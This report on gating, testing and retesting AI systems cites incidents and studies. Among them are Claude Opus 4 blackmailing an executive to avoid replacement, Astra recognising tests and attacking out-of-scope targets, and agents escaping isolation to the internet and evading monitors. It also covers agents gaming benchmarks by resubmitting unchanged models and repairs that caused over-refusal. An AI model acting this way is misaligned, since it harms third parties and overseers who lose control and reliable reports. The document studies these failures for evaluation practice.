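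Tests of AI models have the same weakness, because testers base many of these tests on earlier incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls past incidents a valuable guide (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). It adds that testers must also spot kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an urgent and open problem. Three gates based on the same list of incidents will all miss a failure that isn't on the list.

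### How far one safe stage supports the next

A very safe system can be launched on good evidence even though testing is limited, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how aviation does this. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by then, but there might be only about 1,000 test flights before an aircraft is certified, too few to support a claim about tens of millions of flights. On the day of certification, however, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of service, with a small number of aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

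A calculation shows how large the next step can be. Let c be the engineers' confidence, based on the design and their checks, that the system has no dangerous fault. They don't know how often it would fail if they were wrong. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past operation without failing, and let the next stage be k times as large as that past operation. The chance that the next stage is also free of failures is then

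(c + (1 − c)x^(1+k)) / (c + (1 − c)x).

The engineers don't know x, so they use the value that gives the lowest result. In this worst case, the system has a fault that is rare enough not to have appeared yet but common enough to appear soon.

| Size of the next stage | Lowest chance of no failure, if 90% sure beforehand | If 50% sure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean operation so far | 99.6% | 97% |
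| The same size | 97% | 83% |
| Ten times as large | 93% | 60% |
| 100 times as large | 90.5% | 52% |

Clean operation at one stage is strong evidence about a next stage of similar size, but almost no evidence about one 100 times as large. Suppose the shop starts out 90% sure that its program has no fault of a kind it couldn't tolerate even once. If it runs cleanly for six weeks at 500 customers a week and then goes straight to 100,000, the first week at the new size will have 33 times as many sessions as the whole pilot. The clean pilot raises the shop's confidence that this week will be clean from 90% to only 91%. Growing tenfold or less at each step, and waiting at each size until the clean sessions add up, gives the shop much better evidence about running at 100,000 customers a week.

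The right-hand column shows how much depends on how confident engineers were before anybody used the system. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini analyse this for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, and find that the approach can be sound if the developers have built up enough confidence through design and verification before the cars first go out. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the resulting method, in which a company ties each expansion to a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period. The bound rises as the cars operate safely for longer, and the small early stages limit the harm if the initial confidence was misplaced.

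A gate often leads to new conditions, and the table applies only if conditions stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how confident engineers can be in a self-driving car when it moves to a new setting. In its example, adverse situations make up 9% of driving in the new setting, compared with 14% in the old one, so there is good reason to think that the car will do no worse there. The engineers start out 80% confident that the car meets its safety target, and 200 clean driving scenarios in the new setting raise this to 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 90%. With still more scenarios from the old setting, the figure levels off, because the engineers remain unsure how much of that experience carries over. More driving in the new setting raises their confidence further than more driving in the old one.

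That example is favourable because the new setting is easier. An AI model that moves from a sandbox to a company's internal systems gets more access, so its clean record covers less of what it can now do. More computing power can have a similar effect. AISI found in 2026 that raising an agent's computing limit in a test changes how capable it appears, so a pass under a low limit is poor evidence about a longer run.

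### Models that recognise a test

This arithmetic depends on a system behaving the same way in the test as it will in use. Until American regulators exposed the practice in 2015, Volkswagen deliberately sold diesel cars whose software detected the standard emissions test and cut emissions only while the test ran. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have given the same clean result.

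Language models can pick up signs of a test without being programmed to. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the difference, since whatever made some runs look artificial may also have affected the behaviour. Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested the cause more directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by altering what models wrote in their reasoning. The models broke rules covertly less often when made aware of an alignment test, and more often when made unaware of it.

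Hiding a test from a capable agent is hard. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to conceal where the agent was. OpenClaw still worked out the institute's name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Apollo had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

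In the mildest case, the model's recognition of tests only shrinks the sample. If a tester throws out the half of 1,000 clean runs in which the model recognised the test, the 3/n bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. The problem is worse if the model recognises exactly those tests that give it a reason to break a rule, because the remaining runs then give it no such reason. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, and a tester who relies on its written reasoning will count those runs as valid.

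OpenAI tried to test the models under conditions closer to normal work, using what it calls deployment simulation. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each write a new one. A monitoring program then rated the severity of any misbehaviour. It flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or switching off monitoring, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

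This is better evidence than Apollo's short test, because the tasks came from real work and recognition was much less common. OpenAI also asked a model to tell the simulated turns from the originals. It mistook Astra's simulated turn for the real one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The rate of serious flags is low, at 0.063%, but that is more than 600 in a million tasks. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from that of outside customers.

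A model that recognises that it is being tested doesn't always behave better. If it believes no real person is affected, it may do things it would otherwise avoid, and OpenAI warns that careless behaviour in a test can come from a mistaken belief that the environment is a toy. A bad result in an artificial test can therefore be misleading too.

### Why the ranking of Astra and Sol reversed

In September 2026, OpenAI and AISI each published a test of whether OpenAI's models stay within their assignment. Sol did better than Astra on one test and worse on the other.

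OpenAI's result comes from the decoy tests described earlier, in which Sol attacked the forbidden target in about 56% of runs and Astra never did. The assigned problems were among the hardest in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model retrieves a hidden piece of text to prove it has broken into a target. OpenAI placed a second copy of such a text in the surrounding test equipment, where getting it took about as much effort as one of the easier exercises. Astra solved the assigned problem by permitted means in 1.3% of runs.

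*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test for supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim gets from someone else. AISI had an AI model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In each scenario, an agent is partway through a hacking exercise, all its attempts so far have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated everything the agent dealt with, including the people, so nothing the agent did reached the outside world. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did in 6.3%. The older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

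| | OpenAI's trap test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | Two planted services in the test equipment | Outside software projects on a simulated internet |
| What the agent dealt with | Planted services in a test environment | Responses written by another AI model |
| What counted as a failure | A substantial attack on a planted service | An attempt to deliver malicious code |
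| Developer's safeguards against hacking | Not blocking anything | Off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The differences are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The safeguards don't explain them either, because they could not block anything in either test. The figures therefore reflect the models' own behavior, much of which the safeguards would probably stop in public use.

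The position of the limits probably matters a lot. In OpenAI's test, attacking the forbidden target meant cheating on the test itself, which developers commonly train models not to do. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to match the trap, but that Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across other tasks. In AISI's scenarios, the instructions listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack and didn't mention the internet, so the agent had to infer that everything else was off limits.

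AISI tested how much this mattered by adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions for the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone too far in early tests. Astra took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs with the original instructions and in 4 of 49 with the extra sentence. So much of its misbehaviour came from treating whatever the instructions didn't mention as allowed. But unclear instructions can't explain all of it, because Astra sometimes attacked a target after concluding in its own reasoning that the target was out of scope.

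Astra also asked for permission, which the older models never did. In the same ten scenarios, it asked about a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the automatic reply that such tests normally use, to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Some of these attacks might not have happened if a person had been there to say no, but many agents run without anyone watching.

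Sol's lower rate may partly reflect lower ability. The forbidden action in AISI's test takes many steps, and models sometimes got stuck on an early one until the run ended. A model that gets stuck more often will complete fewer attacks even if it is just as willing. The two models do differ in ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that when AISI later had models attack a well-protected simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. The forbidden target in OpenAI's test was within Sol's ability, so that test is a better measure of Sol's willingness.

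The artificial setting is the hardest factor to judge. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real and correctly identified some of the simulation's mistakes. Souly and colleagues think this may have driven part of the behaviour. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% would be weak evidence of how it behaves on the real internet. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their assignment.

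AISI had seen such behaviour first-hand in July 2026, when agents in a hacking exercise it was running with live internet access began to act against real people and organisations. AISI reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models. OpenAI reports that two of these actions were Sol's, and that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The behaviour in the simulation is therefore not just a product of simulation, although the incident is little evidence of how often Astra behaves this way.

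The rates also depend on the details of a single test. On the day of Astra's release, the system card gave an earlier AISI result: the model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, and in only 2 of 500 when the instructions were clearer. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and gave the AI model that ran it more chances to correct its mistakes. The published figure was 29%. Because the rate changes with the situation, neither 12% nor 29% can be taken as Astra's general rate of misconduct.

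Both rankings can be correct for the situations that produced them. OpenAI warns that its trap test covers two planted services during unusually difficult exercises and is limited evidence about other tasks. The test result supports the narrow claim that Astra is much less likely than Sol to attack the equipment around a test. It doesn't support giving Astra open internet access, vague instructions and nobody to answer its questions, the conditions in which AISI saw it do worse. Anyone deciding whether to take that step would need a test with the same access and instructions. The nearest evidence so far is the 4 failures in 49 runs with clear instructions, and so small a sample is consistent with true failure rates of about 2% to 20% in those ten scenarios.

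## Revising and retesting a system that failed

Suppose the online shop's refund program has failed its gate by issuing thirty forbidden refunds, nearly all to customers who claimed a manager had promised them the money. The shop has to decide what to do with the program.

The shop should contain the failure before anyone looks for the cause. This is easy in the drafting stage, because a clerk reads every reply before it goes out. If the program was already paying refunds by itself, the shop rolls it back to drafting, saves the records of what it did, and searches earlier weeks for forbidden refunds that nobody noticed. A wrong early guess about the cause does little harm while the program can't pay anyone.

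The obvious description of a fault is often too narrow. A program that accepts a customer's story because it mentions a manager may also accept one that mentions a bank, a lawyer or an earlier chat. The shop can check by writing complaints with different stories and seeing which ones the program pays. It should also ask why nobody caught the fault before the clerks did. If the staff wrote the earlier test complaints and never thought to lie in them, for example, the shop has to repair its tests as well as the program.

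After looking for the cause, the shop can repair the program, give it a narrower job or abandon it. A narrower job might be to answer complaints about late parcels and pass everything else to a clerk, which works if the program can reliably tell the two apart. Abandoning the program makes sense if nobody can find the cause, because nobody could then tell whether a repair had removed it.

After a repair, the shop needs to test the program on complaints that nobody used to find or fix the fault, because a program can handle the thirty old complaints correctly and still pay the next customer who lies. The shop should also keep the old complaints as a regression test, which shows whether an old fault has come back.

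The repaired program should then go back to a stage before the one it failed, because the repair may have caused new faults. For example, a program retrained to question customers' claims may refuse refunds they are owed. How far back the program goes depends on how much the repair changed. If the shop only adds a separate rule that sends every complaint about a promise to a clerk, the rest of the program works as before. Retraining could change any of its answers, so the clerks should read every draft again. A program that failed in the first stage repeats that stage.

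### Trying again without a repair

A developer may prefer to rerun the same test, hoping that the failure was bad luck. Suppose a dangerous dosing program has a 20% chance of passing the health service's gate on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it passes at least once is 49% in three attempts (1 − 0.8³) and 67% in five.

The last column below shows the chance that a program is dangerous, for someone who knows only that it passed in the end. It uses the earlier assumptions that 5% of programs are dangerous and that a safe one fails 10% of the time.

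| Tries allowed | A dangerous program passes at least once | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 36% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 67% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 89% | 4.5% |

With enough tries nearly every program passes, so the pass says almost nothing and the chance of danger returns to 5%.

Someone who also hears about the failures should be more worried. A program that failed once and then passed, with no repair in between, has an 8.6% chance of being dangerous, higher than an untested program's. A dangerous program is eight times as likely as a safe one to fail, while a safe program is only 4.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass, so the failure raises the probability of danger more than the pass lowers it.

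Running an unchanged program more times can still be useful if the service sets the number of runs in advance and counts them all, including the failure, because this amounts to a larger test. Rerunning the program until it passes and reporting only the pass is worthless.

### Whether to repair or give up

In the earlier example of 10,000 dosing programs, the gate stopped 400 dangerous programs and 950 safe ones. A program that failed therefore has about a 30% chance (400/1,350) of being dangerous.

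The service should not use such a program on patients again without repairing it. In another pilot, a safe program would gain 85 on average, after accounting for the delay and the false alarms, and a dangerous one would lose 425. The pilot is worth running only if the chance that the program is dangerous is below 85/510, or about 17%. To lower that chance from 30% to 17%, a repair must have at least a 44% chance of removing the danger.

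| Chance that the repair removes the danger | Chance of danger before the retest | After passing a fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 15% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 7% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.7% |

These figures assume that the repair creates no new danger. A laboratory test that puts no patients at risk is worth running even when the chance that the system is dangerous is too high for a pilot, so a doubtful repair should be tested in the laboratory first.

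The service can use the same arithmetic to decide how many repairs to try. Suppose it thought a repair had a 50% chance of working, and the repaired program failed the fresh test as well. The chance of danger is now 58%, and the next repair needs at least a 71% chance of working before another pilot makes sense. The second failure also shows that the developers understood the fault less well than they thought, so the service should be less confident in their next repair. One or two failed repairs are usually enough reason to stop, unless the developers find a cause they had missed.

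### Counting trials after a repair

Suppose the service wants to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The 3/n rule gives 95% confidence. For 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the program needs about 4,600 trials without a failure. If it fails during the test and the engineers fix the fault, they have to decide how many more trials to require.

Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (1997) that treating the repaired program as new and requiring another 4,600 clean trials isn't always cautious, even though it seems strict. Starting again discards the evidence of the failure as well as the clean trials before it.

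A more pessimistic engineer assumes the repair had no effect and counts every trial, including the one that failed. Reaching 99% confidence then takes about 6,640 trials in total.

| The failure came at trial | Clean trials still needed if the count restarts | Clean trials still needed if the failure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,600 | 6,540 |
| 1,000 | 4,600 | 5,640 |
| 2,040 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
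| 4,000 | 4,600 | 2,640 |

A failure at trial 100 suggests a high failure rate, so restarting requires too few trials if the repair did nothing. After a failure at trial 4,000, the pessimist requires fewer further trials than restarting does, but relies on 4,000 results from the old version, which is a mistake if the repair broke something that used to work. Requiring the larger number in each row guards against both errors. A second failure raises the pessimist's total to about 8,400 trials.

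Clean trials from before a repair count only if the repair did not change the behaviour they measured. Engineers can sometimes show this for a small change to ordinary software, but nobody can yet show it for a retrained language model, so its count of clean trials must restart at zero. The count must also restart when the supplier changes the underlying model, when the system gets new tools or a new kind of user, or when the definition of a failure changes. In every case, the failures stay on the record as evidence about the people who built and repaired the system.

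### When developers reuse a test

A developer who repairs a program and retests it on the same questions may remove the symptoms those questions reveal but leave the program dangerous. In the table of repairs, passing a fresh test that catches 80% of dangerous programs lowers the chance that the program is dangerous from 15% to 3.7%. If the developers have tuned the program to the test, so that the test catches only 20%, passing lowers the chance only to 13%.

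A revised system can pass a retest without having improved, even if nobody has looked at the questions. Suppose a program passes if it gets at most five of 100 questions wrong, and its true error rate is 10%. It will pass by luck about 6% of the time. If the developer makes twenty versions, all equally bad, there is a 69% chance that at least one passes, and the developer will probably believe that the repair in that version worked.

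Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015) how repeated use of test data can inflate a score. They generated data in which nothing predicted the answer, so no method could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. An analyst who repeatedly consulted the test data while choosing which variables to include still ended up with a method that scored over 60% on those data. Their remedy is to give analysts access to the test data only through a program that reveals as little as possible and adds random noise to its answers. Evaluators at a gate can similarly tell developers whether a system passed but not which questions it got wrong, though this makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

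In practice, the effect of reusing a test can be mild. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same public test sets for years when Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new ones by the original procedure for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images, not to reuse.

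That is reassuring for someone comparing two systems, but a gate compares one system with a fixed threshold, so a drop of 11 points matters there whatever its cause. A developer repairing a particular failure also has more reason to tailor the system to the test than the researchers in those competitions, who were improving general methods.

### Whether repairs hold on unseen tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested repairs to language models on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They first gave the study a title with a broader claim, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

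The researchers chose ten faults, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests that disguise a harmful aim, and small open models that showed them. Teams of five AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for repairs for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for that fault. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score each repair closed. Anthropic reports that the repairs closed between 26% and 96% of this gap on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

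Each fault had one further benchmark that the agents did not know about, and the top-scoring repair beat the untreated model on it for all ten faults. The researchers then used this benchmark to choose which of the leading repairs to examine further, so they needed a fresh test of the one they chose. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult conversations for another and a judge grades the worst behaviour. The repaired models did better than the untreated ones for almost every fault and conversation length. Most of the benefit also carried over when the researchers applied the same repairs to larger models.

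So the repairs generally held, but a better score on an unseen test does not mean the fault is gone. The repair for deception closed more than 80% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents had worked on. In Petri's conversations, which are scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), it lowered the score only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way to the best score. The repair for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, lowered the Petri score from 8.7 to 2.1.

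Several different benchmarks seem essential. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best repair closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same repair closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse by 11.9% on a third, neither of which the team had used. Similarly, three teams working on disguised harmful requests each improved the model's score on their own benchmark, but on the tests they had not used, their best repairs did no better on average than the untreated model. The agents had not seen any questions, so they could not have trained the models on the answers, and had instead repaired only what one style of test measured.

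When agents cheated, they usually retested a model without repairing it. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a repair that already worked.

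A repair also has to leave the system useful. In a week-long run on a larger model, Chen and colleagues rejected the highest-scoring repair because the model refused too many harmless requests, even though it closed far more of the gap than the eventual winner. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of that run's 73 rejections. Their checks for other damage in the main study were weaker. The repaired models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by around ten points in half of them, but still passed because the test was too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

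Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In this experiment the agents were trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the 65% does not come from an unseen test. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks. Until somebody does, a developer who keeps training a repaired model should test for the old fault again at the end.

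All ten faults were ones that existing tests could measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried about research tasks where people cannot easily tell good work from bad. They argue that even if the AI agents doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone, the agents and their human supervisors may miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a repair that failed. Adding agents would not help much with these shared errors, just as adding gates does not help with a fault that every gate misses.

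### The drug regulator's "not yet"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for a failed gate. When it decides not to approve a drug application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter. In the letter, the agency describes the deficiencies its reviewers found and, where possible, recommends ways to fix them. The company can address the deficiencies and resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. It can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

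Leonard Sacks and colleagues, in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs, 2000–2012* (2014), followed 302 new drugs. The FDA approved 151 of them at the first attempt. Of the 151 it refused, it later approved 71, or 47%, after a median delay of 435 days. (The FDA adopted the present form of letter in 2008, so the earlier refusals came in other forms.)

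The FDA had found the evidence of benefit inadequate for 76% of the drugs it never approved, but for only 39% of those it approved later. Safety concerns were about equally common in the two groups, at 54% and 52%. It seems that companies could often answer a safety concern, but many drugs with poor evidence of benefit probably did not work well enough.

A drug company cannot change the molecule it has tested, so it usually changes the dose, narrows the group of patients, improves the factory or designs a better trial. A new trial involves new patients, which makes the retest fresh almost automatically. An AI developer can change the system itself, which gives it more ways to repair a fault but also makes the earlier evidence less relevant and lets the developer tune the system to the test. AI developers could still copy the written list of deficiencies, which would let an outsider check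 a later version against the reasons for the refusal.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that followed most of the procedure. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. It once published its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although it was instructed to post them only on Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work, so the company could not fully undo the release.

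OpenAI paused access and looked for causes in the model and in its own controls. The model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. The controls mostly checked one action at a time and could miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The tests before deployment had caught neither problem because OpenAI had designed them for shorter tasks.

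OpenAI trained the model to retain its instructions, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model had explored other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

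This was a regression test using situations from the failures that had prompted the repair, so a good result could not show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI noted that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. It did not publish the number of replays or the share that the safeguards caught.

The fresh evidence came after OpenAI restored limited access, with safeguards that it had deliberately made too cautious at first. In the several weeks before its report on 20 July, it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. Real work is a better test than a replay, and OpenAI was right to limit access while running it. But without the number of sessions, nobody outside OpenAI can work out what failure rate this result rules out. OpenAI was also relying partly on the new monitor to find failures, and any that the monitor missed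 would not be in the count.

### The training pauses of August and September

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, the same day it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems. After this step to contain the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume, so it didn't treat all work as equally dangerous and some safety research could return early.

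In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development work over safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August, while it trained and tested smaller models, which is a way of re-entering the process at an earlier stage.

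OpenAI was less clear about which failure it was repairing. According to Fortune, it told reporters in August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. In September, OpenAI wrote that after the incident it had put its commitment to slow or stop unsafe work "into action" by pausing the training. Both statements can be true, since the company was also worried about Astra's hacking ability. But outsiders need to know what the fault was before they can judge whether a repair removed it.

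The August repairs got an unplanned test on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had rested on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The isolation failed, but Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

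The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left people unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Under the rules OpenAI had published in August for its most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If those rules covered this alert, as one would expect, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The incident was a single new test of the August repairs, and it was more informative than a replay would have been.

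News reports give different dates for when it happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but the incident report that Business Standard quotes gives 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, so that is the right date, and NDTV's "2" is probably "20" with the zero missing.

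OpenAI abandoned the affected model, saying it would not resume training it "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". That decision looks sensible, because the obvious repair would have been to penalise the behaviour, and OpenAI was already doing that.

OpenAI also paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system further. The second condition, as worded, required a test but included no standard for passing it. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the research environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed on 1 October, but no longer allowed internet access when training its strongest models.

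This retest was much fresher than the replays, because the agents looked for new weaknesses instead of repeating the September incident. But their findings were then used to repair the system, so showing that the repaired system was secure would take another round of attacks, on the final version, that found nothing serious. OpenAI's statement in The Tribune describes attacks, repairs and resumption but does not mention such a round. It claims that the testers found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which does not rule out harder routes.

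The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October.

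A retest should always use the version that people will run. One of the flaws OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so people who installed the latest release still had the flaw months later.

By the end of October, OpenAI had also tested its expanded monitoring on recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is a large improvement on the old failure, but this was again a regression test, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after that incident. Recorded agents also can't react to the new safeguards. The 15-minute alert in September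 is better evidence, though it comes from a single case.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its assignment and for how it described its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assignment and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 gave up less than earlier models.

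A crude repair would make the model stop whenever it met an obstacle, which would probably improve its score for staying within bounds but make it much less useful. Chen and colleagues' agents took the same kind of shortcut when they made models safer by having them refuse harmless requests. A retest of GPT-6.1's successor therefore has to measure both usefulness and staying within bounds on the same tasks, including tasks where the model should respond to an obstacle by continuing to try permitted methods.

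Reports differed on what OpenAI had decided. The Associated Press (2026) called it a delay, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reported that the company had scrapped the release. OpenAI kept the base model for further training, so the decision was to stop this version and revise the model it was built on. Any clean results from GPT-6.1 would be weak evidence about the retrained model, and the count of clean results would have to start again.

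GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later. Its tighter limits on cybersecurity work guard against misuse by customers, but they do not fix either of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, which involved how the model itself behaved and what it reported to users. To show that it had fixed those faults, OpenAI would need to compare the two versions on tasks it had not used to make the fixes, and state the score that GPT-6.1 had failed to reach.

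## How failed gates are explained away

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back when it failed its gate. But organisations often persuade themselves that a failed system did not really fail, and let it advance without repairing it.

Suppose the manager of the online shop wants the refund program running by Christmas, but the clerks have found thirty forbidden refunds in 2,000 drafts and the limit is four. He could decide that it's good service to refund customers who say they were promised a refund, and stop counting those refunds as faults. He could raise the limit to forty. He could count only the complaints about late parcels, where the program made two mistakes. If a clerk tells him the program seems easy to fool, he could reply that her impression isn't one of the criteria. Or he could ask the clerks to prove that the program will lose money, and launch it when they can't. In each case the program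 would pass without being fixed, and would still pay anyone who mentions a manager.

These explanations are hard to resist because each is sometimes right. Some limits are too strict, and some clerks worry too much.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint between two segments of a booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the company. Neither had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, so by the original standard any burnt ring was a failure.

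On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 53 thousandths of an inch into an O-ring that sealed a booster joint. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, traced how NASA and Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, responded to this and later damage. After gas burned two more rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch. In a laboratory test, a ring with 95 thousandths missing still sealed. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying, now treating burnt rings as expected as long as the damage stayed within the limit.

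In January 1985 the shuttle made its coldest launch up to then, with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Soot got past the first ring in two joints between segments, and in one of them heat reached the backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable".

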